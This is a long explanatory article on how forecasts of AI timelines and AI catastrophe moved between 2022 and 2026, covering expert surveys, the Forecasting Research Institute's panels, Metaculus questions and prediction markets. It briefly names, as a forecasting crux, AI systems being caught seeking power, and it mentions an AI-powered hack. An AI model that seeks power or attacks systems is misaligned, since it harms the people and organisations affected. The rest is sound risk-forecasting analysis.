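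Among questions due to resolve by 2030, each group's most valuable crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, these people were alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The median sceptic would not change their forecast at all if alignment researchers changed their minds, so this question would widen the expected disagreement between the groups by about 10%. Participants probably meant that a change of mind among people whose reasoning they trust would suggest that strong new evidence had appeared, not that they would copy their peers.

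The concerned group gave most weight to their peers, followed by war between major powers, the METR result and a theoretical solution to alignment. The sceptics cared about technology capable of killing everyone and about AI systems caught seeking power. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing before release.

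Evidence arriving by 2030 could still settle much despite the 5% figure, because the institute did not ask what people would think if several cruxes came true together, and the separate percentages can't simply be added. There is also a mathematical limit on how much a sceptic can expect to learn. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any news that would raise their forecast to 1%, or their forecast should already be higher. With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking below the top few questions is noise.

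### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups thought very capable AI was likely to arrive this century, so doubt about its arrival does not explain the sceptics' low estimate of the risk. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that someone would develop "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median concerned participant gave 88%.

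The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely or might find it too expensive.

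A participant suggested asking about a broader set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being so severe that the median country scores below 4 out of 10 on a survey of life satisfaction, compared with about 5.7 in 2020–2022. These were the median probabilities that AI causes at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
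|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the full thousand years, the concerned group put the risk at about 40% and the sceptics at 30%. This is real common ground, and several sceptics said they considered even a 1% risk alarmingly high. But the similar totals partly describe different events. For the period before 2100, the sceptics mostly feared miserable lives, while the concerned group mostly feared extinction. The sceptics gave a 4% chance to a surveillance dystopia or similar deliberate misuse, twice the concerned group's figure. The survey did not separate the outcomes for later centuries, so it is unclear how much of the sceptics' 30% is extinction risk.

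The severity of the outcome alone doesn't explain the disagreement about this century either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which wouldn't require reaching the last survivors, the median was 32% among the worried experts and 1% among the sceptical forecasters. The ratio between the medians fell from well over 100 to 32, but the gap in percentage points did not shrink.

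### How fast the world changes, and who has to prove what

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years will die out within eighty. They expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and doubted that arguments with many untested steps could predict otherwise. The concerned group thought it more extraordinary to expect humans to keep thriving beside something much cleverer, given how many large animals died out after humans reached their continents.

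One concerned participant, Teshi, said the two groups multiply different probabilities. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on which outcome a person treats as the default.

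Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post argued over who should bear the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned side needs long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with history, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another agreed but did not think this excused the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had not persuaded people with excellent forecasting records. That reply has some force, but those forecasting records come mostly from questions that resolve within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that they can forecast technology over many decades.

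### Evidence about change over time

Neither median represents general opinion, because the institute chose participants who disagreed. The concerned group's final figure of 20% is nearly seven times the probability of extinction that the tournament's AI experts gave. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*, but its forecasts date from the spring of 2023.

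The study is still better than most surveys at tracking change because it followed the same 22 people for eight weeks. Intensive debate barely changed either group's views, but a few concerned participants changed theirs considerably in response to news. The study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so separating the effects of news and debate depends on the reasons participants gave.

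The participants were also bad at predicting what would change their estimates. Concerned forecasters often said that particular AI policies would make little difference, yet three of them lowered their estimates when policymakers started paying attention. Conditional forecasts also varied with the time participants spent on them. When asked to suppose that AI had caused two escalating disasters by 2030, concerned participants gave a median probability of existential catastrophe of 37% after about ten minutes' thought, and 17% in the version that allowed an hour.

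Participants also did not expect every impressive AI achievement to change their risk forecasts. The mathematics question in the first table covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved Hilbert and Millennium Prize problems. It is the only one of the five questions for which the sceptics gave "yes" a higher chance than the concerned group did. By participants' own 2023 estimates, a "yes" would barely change the median sceptic's risk forecast and would, if anything, make the concerned group slightly less worried.

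## How far forecasts of AI progress moved between 2023 and 2026

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, AI researchers' median risk estimate stayed at 5%, but their forecasts for advanced AI moved more than a decade earlier. Other groups have since changed their forecasts, though not always in the same direction. AGI forecasts also depend heavily on who answers and how the question defines AGI.

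### Researchers in 2022 and 2023

In 2022, respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047, and the date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. The 50% date had moved only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, so nearly all of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release.

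Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get the years above, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, rather than taking the median answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the fitting and the averaging both involve judgement calls, so another analyst could get different years from the same answers.

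The forecasts depended heavily on the form of the question. Half of the respondents named the years in which HLMI would reach given probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for given years. In 2023, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, a gap wider than the thirteen-year change between the surveys. The change still looks real, because both surveys used both forms, and even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that remained until 2060.

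The survey also asked 774 people when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2136 in the 2016 survey. This is 69 years later than the 2047 date for HLMI, a gap that is hard to explain because HLMI already covers every task. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought about whole occupations, or may have dated the adoption of AI rather than its feasibility. Also, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

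Forecasts for concrete tasks changed much less. The expected date moved one year earlier on average across the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, and it moved later for 11 of them. Researchers apparently changed their minds less about what AI would do in the next few years than about when it would be able to do everything.

### Metaculus users, 2022 to 2026

Metaculus shows how forecasts changed after the 2023 survey. Its main AGI question is when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a "general AI system". According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a questioner tries to expose it as a machine, and must have broad expertise and robotic skills. A companion question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has easier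 tests.

The Lifeboat Foundation reposted The Decoder's article on 18 July 2023, so the article's readings date from about that time. Later readings come from Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), a copy of the question page at Longterm Wiki, and Metaculus itself.

| Date of reading | General AI (years away) | Weakly general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Mid-2057 (35) | – | The Decoder |
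| July 2023 | October 2031 (8.2) | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 (6.5) | – | Wiblin |
| About the end of October 2025 | – | October 2027 | Anthony |
| January 2026 | November 2033 (7.8) | – | Wiblin |
| March 2026 | September 2032 (6.5) | – | Longterm Wiki |
| After mid-May 2026 | November 2030 (under 4.5) | September 2027 | Metaculus |

Nearly all of the shortening had happened by the middle of 2023. The forecast date for general AI moved more than 25 years earlier in about a year, then only eleven months earlier over the following three years or so. The eleven-month shift slightly understates how much forecasters' expectations of progress rose, because a forecaster who learns only that AGI has not arrived yet should move the date a little later. The forecast date for weakly general AI, by contrast, moved twenty months later, and January 2026 passed without anyone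 meeting the criteria. Uncertainty remains wide, with Metaculus showing a range around November 2030 that runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

During 2025, the main date moved later by more than two years, largely because of disappointment with reasoning models. These language models work through a problem at length before answering, which developers train them to do by rewarding correct answers in fields such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024.

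In January 2026, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described how expectations for AI progress rose sharply in early 2025 and fell later that year. He gave two reasons for the fall, though he said he had limited confidence in this explanation. The models' new skills did not carry over to messier jobs such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models longer to think, and the world had too few chips to increase thinking time by another factor of ten or a hundred.

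In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026), Wiblin called his earlier piece possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. In December 2025, programmers had discovered that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish sizeable projects on its own. Wiblin had also come to think that longer thinking time explained less of the improvement than he had believed.

Wiblin puts most weight on an index of 40 benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI. It rose two to three times as fast after September 2024 as it had from 2022 to 2024. Other analyses of the data give a smaller acceleration, but Wiblin finds that even the most pessimistic shows AI advancing as fast as ever in late 2025. If he is right, Metaculus users moved their forecast dates later during a year in which progress had not slowed, so a shift of a year or two on the site is weak evidence of a change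 in the technology.

### How the 2022 tournament's short-run forecasts turned out

Forecasters had good reason to expect faster AI progress than they had expected in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-run questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

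| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but across all questions within the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may have been more accurate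 on AI simply because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own subject, and AI did progress rapidly.

Participants' accuracy was unrelated to their long-run forecasts, so the scores did not help to settle the disagreement about existential risk. This is a weak test, though, because a good score on the questions is little evidence that someone could foresee an upheaval. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, and individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

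A more relevant question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow the same people's opinions over time. Its members are 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

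About once a month, the panel answers five or six questions on subjects such as electricity use, hiring and robotics. In its ninth survey, it also forecast catastrophes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year's participation, superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. It scores probability forecasts with the Brier score and forecasts of quantities with similar rules. If no reliable data exist when a question is due to be resolved, the panel estimates the answer.

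Only about 7% of the experts on the institute's recruitment lists had completed a survey when Murphy and colleagues wrote. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, at 28% of the experts who responded and 14% of those invited, while staff of leading AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% and 18%. When the institute reweighted the answers for these and other imbalances, the results hardly changed. This is reassuring after the doubts about the tournament's experts, although weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

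LEAP's experts have underestimated near-term progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the model had solved five problems out of 15, which makes the miss less dramatic than it looks.

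Forecasts about longer tasks also quickly became outdated. METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. In a survey in the spring of 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

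In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Researchers in the 2023 survey had given AI an even chance of solving such problems by around 2050.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect high scores and still have a late AGI date if they think benchmarks capture little of what real work requires, so people who underestimate benchmark scores need not bring their AGI dates forward.

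### AI's expected impact by 2040

In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its members about AI's overall impact on society by 2040. Members divided their probability among the ten levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each level stands for a much larger impact than the one below it. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

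The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' rise was about twice the experts', which narrowed the gap between the two groups by more than half. Because the same people answered both times, changes in membership can't explain these rises. The public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

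These are modest changes for nine months in which AI agents became far more useful. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The average probability of level 9 or 10, the top of the scale, changed much less, from 32% among all experts who answered the 2025 survey to 35% among all who answered in 2026.

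The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad, so a forecast of a higher level is not necessarily a forecast of disaster. In the same 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

### Why the panel's AGI dates are so late

The 2026 survey also asked about AGI, and the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates are later than Metaculus's November 2030 and the 2026 to 2029 range that Murphy and colleagues give for AI company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI.

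Members gave these dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, so the dates without that assumption are later. The experts' median forecasts were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held these median views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, which is half of 80%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), and interpolating between the medians puts that at around 2057.

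LEAP's forecast for AGI is late partly because its definition is strict. The system must be commercially available and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. It may cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. A single occupation in which AI fell short could delay AGI for years under this definition, even if AI had already transformed the rest of the economy. Metaculus's criterion is closer to a demonstration, in which a system passes a fixed set of tests.

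But definitions can't explain the whole gap, so some of it must come from who is answering or how they approach the question. Metaculus's definition includes robotic skills and LEAP's doesn't, which should make the Metaculus date later. HLMI looks harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI in most respects, since it covers physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, about ten years before the date implied by the LEAP experts' answers.

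The closest before-and-after comparison of superforecasters' AGI dates uses the tournament's question about whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. In 2022, about thirty superforecasters gave a median probability of 20.5% that he would do so by 2050. The LEAP superforecasters' answers in 2026 imply about 40% by 2047, nearly double for a slightly earlier date. The tournament's experts had already given about 46% for 2050, compared with the 40% implied by LEAP's experts. Only about fifteen experts answered in 2022, and the institute recruited the two expert groups differently, so the lower figure is not good evidence that experts' timelines lengthened. The superforecasters' answers do suggest that they have moved towards a view of AGI's arrival that many experts already held before ChatGPT.

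## Metaculus forecasts of AI catastrophe, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 and 2023, Metaculus users moved their expected date for general AI earlier and raised their forecasts of AI risk. In June 2022, the site's skill-weighted forecasts implied a 3.06% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. By September 2023, the implied chance was 6.16%. AI researchers' median answer did not change over that period.

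The rise on Metaculus does not seem to have continued. From late 2024 to mid-2026, the forecast risk of AI catastrophe was roughly flat, and the forecast risk that AI kills nearly everyone fell. These later figures combine users' forecasts in a different way from the earlier ones, so plotting both sets as one line would give a misleading trend.

### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

The community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus excludes bots by default, orders users' current forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*th forecast a weight proportional to e^√*n*. On a question with 400 forecasters, the newest 26 or so hold half the total weight, and on a question with 76, the newest ten do. The figure can therefore respond quickly to news, but a few dozen people can also move it on a question with hundreds of forecasters.

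Until November 2024 Metaculus also maintained a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with good track records and adjusted for errors in calibration. On ordinary questions that resolved in 2021, it was about as accurate as the community prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 compared with 0.108. The two differed widely on extreme risks. At one point the community predictions implied a 12.16% chance that the human population would fall by 95% by 2100, from any cause, while the skill-weighted forecasts implied 3.66%.

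Metaculus scores users by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a Baseline score equal to 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is that probability. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and a confident correct forecast scores almost 100. The site accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the lowest possible score is −897. A second measure, the Peer score, compares each user's logarithm with those of everyone else on the question. Metaculus averages both scores over the question's lifetime, so a forecast that stands for a year counts for more than one that stands for a day.

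Like the Brier score, these scores reward honest forecasts, but only if Metaculus will eventually score the question whatever the outcome, which is doubtful when one possible outcome is human extinction.

### The Ragnarök questions

The site's most detailed risk forecasts come from a series that a user called Tamay began in October 2018 and named after Ragnarök, the end of the world in Norse myth. The first question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), counts any such fall within five years or less, whatever the cause. Further questions ask which cause will be responsible if this happens. To count as an AI catastrophe, it must result "principally" from the deployment of AI systems. A last set asks whether a catastrophe from a given cause will reduce the population by 95% or more within 25 years. Tamay calls this near-extinction, but it could leave as many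 as 400 million people alive, far more than the 5,000 in the 2022 tournament's definition of extinction.

Multiplying the answers gives the risk from AI. In about October 2024, Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* showed a 30% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, a 37% chance that AI would be the cause, and a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people:

AI catastrophe: 0.30 × 0.37 = 0.111, or 11.1%

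AI near-extinction: 0.111 × 0.68 = 0.075, or 7.5%

This is correct for one person whose forecasts are consistent. The result is harder to interpret for a crowd because different people answer each question. For example, only 226 users had answered the question about 95% deaths, while 368 had answered the one about AI as the cause. The product of the medians also may not equal the median of the individual users' products.

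The shares that users give to each cause are also inconsistent. In one set of readings, AI had 34%, nuclear war 30%, causes outside the list 21%, natural pandemics 11%, climate change 6% and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 105%, even without engineered pathogens, which have a separate question. More than one catastrophe could occur before 2100, which might explain some of the excess. But inconsistency is to be expected, because Metaculus does nothing to make the answers consistent.

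The series also starts from a high estimate of overall risk, with Metaculus users recently giving a 33% to 35% chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put that chance at about 9%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, slightly less than a quarter of the total. By June 2026 Metaculus users also attributed a quarter of the risk to AI. The two groups therefore disagree much more about the overall risk than about AI's share of it. A reader who thinks Metaculus users overestimate the overall risk can reduce their AI figure in proportion.

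### The rise from 2022 to 2023

The skill-weighted forecast of an AI catastrophe doubled between 19 June 2022 and 24 September 2023. The forecast of AI near-extinction slightly more than doubled, from 1.56% to 3.39%. In both years, near-extinction made up a little over half of the catastrophe risk. Users had evidently come to think an AI catastrophe more likely, but not much more likely to lead to near-extinction if it happened.

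Forecasts for other dangers give some idea of how much these numbers ordinarily change. Over the same fifteen months, the forecast risk of a nuclear catastrophe rose by about half, from 1.87% to 2.86%, and the risk from engineered pathogens fell by about a third, from 2.21% to 1.52%. The rise for AI was larger than either change, and both AI figures moved together, so it was probably a real change in opinion. Two readings aren't enough to tell whether it followed the release of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, or an influx of new users.

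### Readings from 2024 to 2026

The next table gives community predictions, with approximate dates. The last two columns are products of the others wherever the necessary figures come from about the same time, except in the row for March 2026.

| Date | Catastrophe from any cause | AI is the cause | AI catastrophe kills 95% | AI catastrophe | AI near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
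| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| March 2025 | – | 30% | – | – | – |
| August 2025 | 35% | – | 22% | – | – |
| October 2025 | 33% | 27% | – | 8.9% | – |
| November 2025 | 35% | – | – | – | – |
| March 2026 | – | – | – | – | About 3% |
| June 2026 | – | 25% | 30% | – | – |

The March 2026 figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), which reports a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction from all causes by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Growiec and Prettner call this a mean, but Metaculus displays medians. The March figure agrees well with the neighbouring rows. Combining the June 2026 answers with the 35% from the previous November gives 8.8% for an AI catastrophe and 2.6% for AI near-extinction.

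Changes of a couple of points in any column are meaningless. The any-cause figure rose from 33% to 35% in one month with no net change in the number of forecasters. Tamay's October 2024 reading of AI's share was 35%, while another reading from that month was 37%.

Larger changes can also be noise, because users disagree so much. In March 2025, according to Metaculus, the middle half of the answers on AI's share ranged from 10% to 66.6%. Because the answers vary so widely and the newest forecasts get so much weight, the median has a standard error of roughly six or seven points, even if new forecasters resemble the old ones. AI's share fell by twelve points between October 2024 and June 2026. This fall is more likely than not to be real, because the decline has been steady since early 2025, but chance could still explain it.

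The drop in the 95% figure is much harder to put down to chance. It fell from 68% to 22% in ten months and had recovered only to 30% by June 2026, when Metaculus listed 329 forecasters. The net fall is 38 points, and the standard error is about ten. This drop accounts for most of the decline in the forecast for AI near-extinction, from 7.5% to about 3%. But about a hundred people joined the question in that time, and Metaculus gives newcomers' forecasts much more weight than those of users who forecast years ago and never returned, so the change may reflect different people answering rather than anyone becoming more optimistic.

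The Metaculus forecast for an AI catastrophe was 11.1% in October 2024 and has been about 9% since October 2025. It did not double again, and it has not clearly moved in either direction.

The June 2022 forecast of 1.56% for AI near-extinction is skill-weighted and the March 2026 forecast of 3% is not, so the two figures don't show that the risk doubled. The two methods once differed by a factor of 3.3 on near-extinction from all causes. If that factor had applied to AI in June 2022, the unweighted community figure would have been about 5%, and the forecast would have fallen by March 2026. The factor may have been different in 2022, so the safest comparisons are those within each period.

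### The warnings of September 2026

The June 2026 readings came before the risk of extinction suddenly became mainstream news. That September, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a post that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, found it unclear why this post provoked such a strong reaction, since prominent researchers had been issuing similar warnings for years. One possible reason is that it came soon after a disturbing AI-powered hack of the company Hugging Face.

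Hubinger's estimate is far above anything in the Ragnarök series. The probability of literal extinction within ten years is more than three times what Metaculus users gave for near-extinction from AI over the rest of the century. Headlines tended to hide such differences in wording. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others use it more broadly.

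Harford also reports much lower figures from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems make the forecasts. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. These forecasts can't substitute for a later Metaculus forecast, because the Metaculus community prediction normally excludes bots and the Ragnarök questions run to 2100.

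### Questions that contradict one another

Metaculus also has questions that ask about extinction directly, without a chain of conditions. Their medians are very low.

| Question | Date | Median | Mean | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | October 2025 | 1% | – | About 1,800 |
| AI cuts the population below 5,000 by 2100 | January 2025 | 1% | 19.1% | 44 |
| AI cuts the population below 5,000 by 2100 | October 2025 | 2% | – | 76 |
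| Humans extinct five years after AGI | October 2024 | 1% | 13.2% | 70 |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | Early 2025 | 7% | – | – |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | October 2025 | 2% | – | 142 |

The median forecast on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) rose to 7% in early 2025 and then fell back. Without that reading, the risk would seem to have doubled in a year, which is a reason for caution about the other readings. The page also rounds to whole percentages, so a move from 1% to 2% could reflect a tiny change.

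The 2% from October 2025 conflicts with the 1% in jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). Metaculus users expected general AI in the early 2030s. If there is a 2% chance that humans die out within five years of its arrival, nearly all of that chance falls before 2100, so the chance of extinction from all causes by then can't be only 1%. Rounding might hide part of the conflict. A more general explanation is that the two questions attract different people, few of whom check one answer against the other. A separate question, on how the risk depends on when AGI arrives, produces far higher figures.

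Other differences are less of a problem than they look. A 5% chance of near-extinction is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction, because survivors might recover. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast was a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. Multiplying 5% by 22% gives 1.1%, close to the 1% chance of extinction.

The fit is worse for AI alone. In lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), the median was 2%. Together with the 3% for near-extinction, this implies that about two-thirds of the AI disasters that kill 95% of people would go on to kill almost everyone else. An AI, unlike a pandemic, might deliberately pursue the survivors, which could justify that estimate. But only 76 people had answered the 5,000 question and 44 the one about recovery, so the apparent disagreement may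 not reflect any reasoning.

With so few forecasters, the choice of average also makes a large difference. In January 2025 the median probability for a population below 5,000 was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. A gap like this can arise when nearly a fifth of forecasters think the disaster almost certain and the rest put it at about 1%. The median would then reflect what most forecasters think, but no forecaster would have given a probability near the mean.

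Forecasts hardly change on some of the questions with the fewest forecasters. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021) gave a 23.9% chance that a catastrophe from a cause outside the main list would kill 95% of people, based on 30 forecasters. The figure was still 23.9% that August, more likely because nobody had revisited the question than because everybody had reconsidered and agreed.

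### No points after the end of the world

Suppose a user believes there is a 10% chance of extinction. Entering 10% earns a Baseline score of 85 if humanity survives and −232 if it doesn't, for an expected score of about 53. Entering 0.1%, the lowest forecast allowed, earns 99.9 or −897, for an expected score of about 0.2. The honest forecast has a much higher expected score only because the penalty for entering 0.1% and being wrong is so large. But 0.1% scores higher than 10% if humanity survives, and nobody would be left to impose the penalty if it doesn't.

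Users noticed this long ago. A half-joking comment on one question about the year 2100 recommended entering the lowest possible probability for this reason. Another user replied that the strategy makes little sense even for someone who cares only about points, since by 2100 that person will almost certainly be dead, Metaculus will have closed, or the points will be worthless. A third user estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus would still exist and a 1% chance that a given user would be alive. After allowing for the chance that a survivor would no longer care, the third user put the probability of ever enjoying the points at about one in 10,000.

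The reply is convincing about deliberate cheating on questions for 2100, but it applies equally to honest effort. If points in 2100 are worthless, they give no one a reason to spend an afternoon on the forecast, and the answers become more like those in an unpaid opinion survey. The user who replied also accepted that forecasters could be tempted to cheat on questions with nearer dates. will_aldred's question is due to close in January 2036, when many of its forecasters may still be checking their rankings.

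Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic because of this problem. A constant bias of this kind would lower the figures for 2024 and 2026 alike, so it would affect the level of the forecasts more than the trend.

The conditional Ragnarök questions have a different weakness, because Metaculus annuls a conditional question when its condition isn't met. A forecast that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people is therefore scored only if an AI catastrophe happens. This gives users no reason to lower their answers deliberately, but also almost no reason to make them accurate. The figure that fell most after 2024 comes from one of these questions.

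Forecasts of smaller disasters avoid most of this trouble because people would survive to count the losses. In early 2025, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. Harford thinks observable losses might tell us something about larger risks. They could at least show which forecasters are badly wrong about how often AI systems fail, but a forecaster could predict accidents of that size very well without knowing whether AI will kill a billion people.

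## Prediction markets on AI catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Metaculus users, traders on a prediction market stake money or a play currency on their forecasts. On most questions this rewards careful thought, but on extinction it rewards betting against the disaster whatever the trader believes. Markets on human extinction from AI exist mostly on the play-money site Manifold. Prices for extinction before 2030 fell between 2023 and 2025, but this probably does not show that traders changed their view of the risk.

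### From price to probability

*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) describes the usual way to read a market price as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for $0.75, the market probability of the event is 75%. Someone who puts the chance at 85% expects to gain ten cents per contract and buys, which raises the price. Someone who puts it at 60% buys the opposite contract for $0.25, which lowers the price of the first.

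People on Manifold trade in a currency called mana. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) explains that any user can open a yes-or-no market, write its rules, trade in it and decide how it resolves. An automated market maker always quotes a price and moves it with each purchase, so a market can show a precise-looking probability after a few small bets. In one 2023 market, bets of about 300 mana, then worth $3, caused visible spikes, according to *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement*.

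A price also depends on who is trading and how much they have. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) models cautious traders with different beliefs and finds that, for a wide range of attitudes to risk, the price settles at a kind of average of those beliefs, weighted by each trader's wealth and caution. For example, if the weights are proportional to wealth, and sceptics who put the risk at 3% hold three-quarters of the mana while worried traders who put it at 40% hold the rest, the price will be about 12%. If the worried traders then move half of their mana to other markets without anyone changing their beliefs, the price drops to about 8%.

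### A bet nobody can win

A trader who believes an event has a 10% chance of happening would ordinarily value a "yes" share paying 100 mana at 10 mana, and a "no" share at 90. If the event is AI killing everyone before 2030, a "yes" share held to the end is worth nothing to the trader, who would be dead when it paid.

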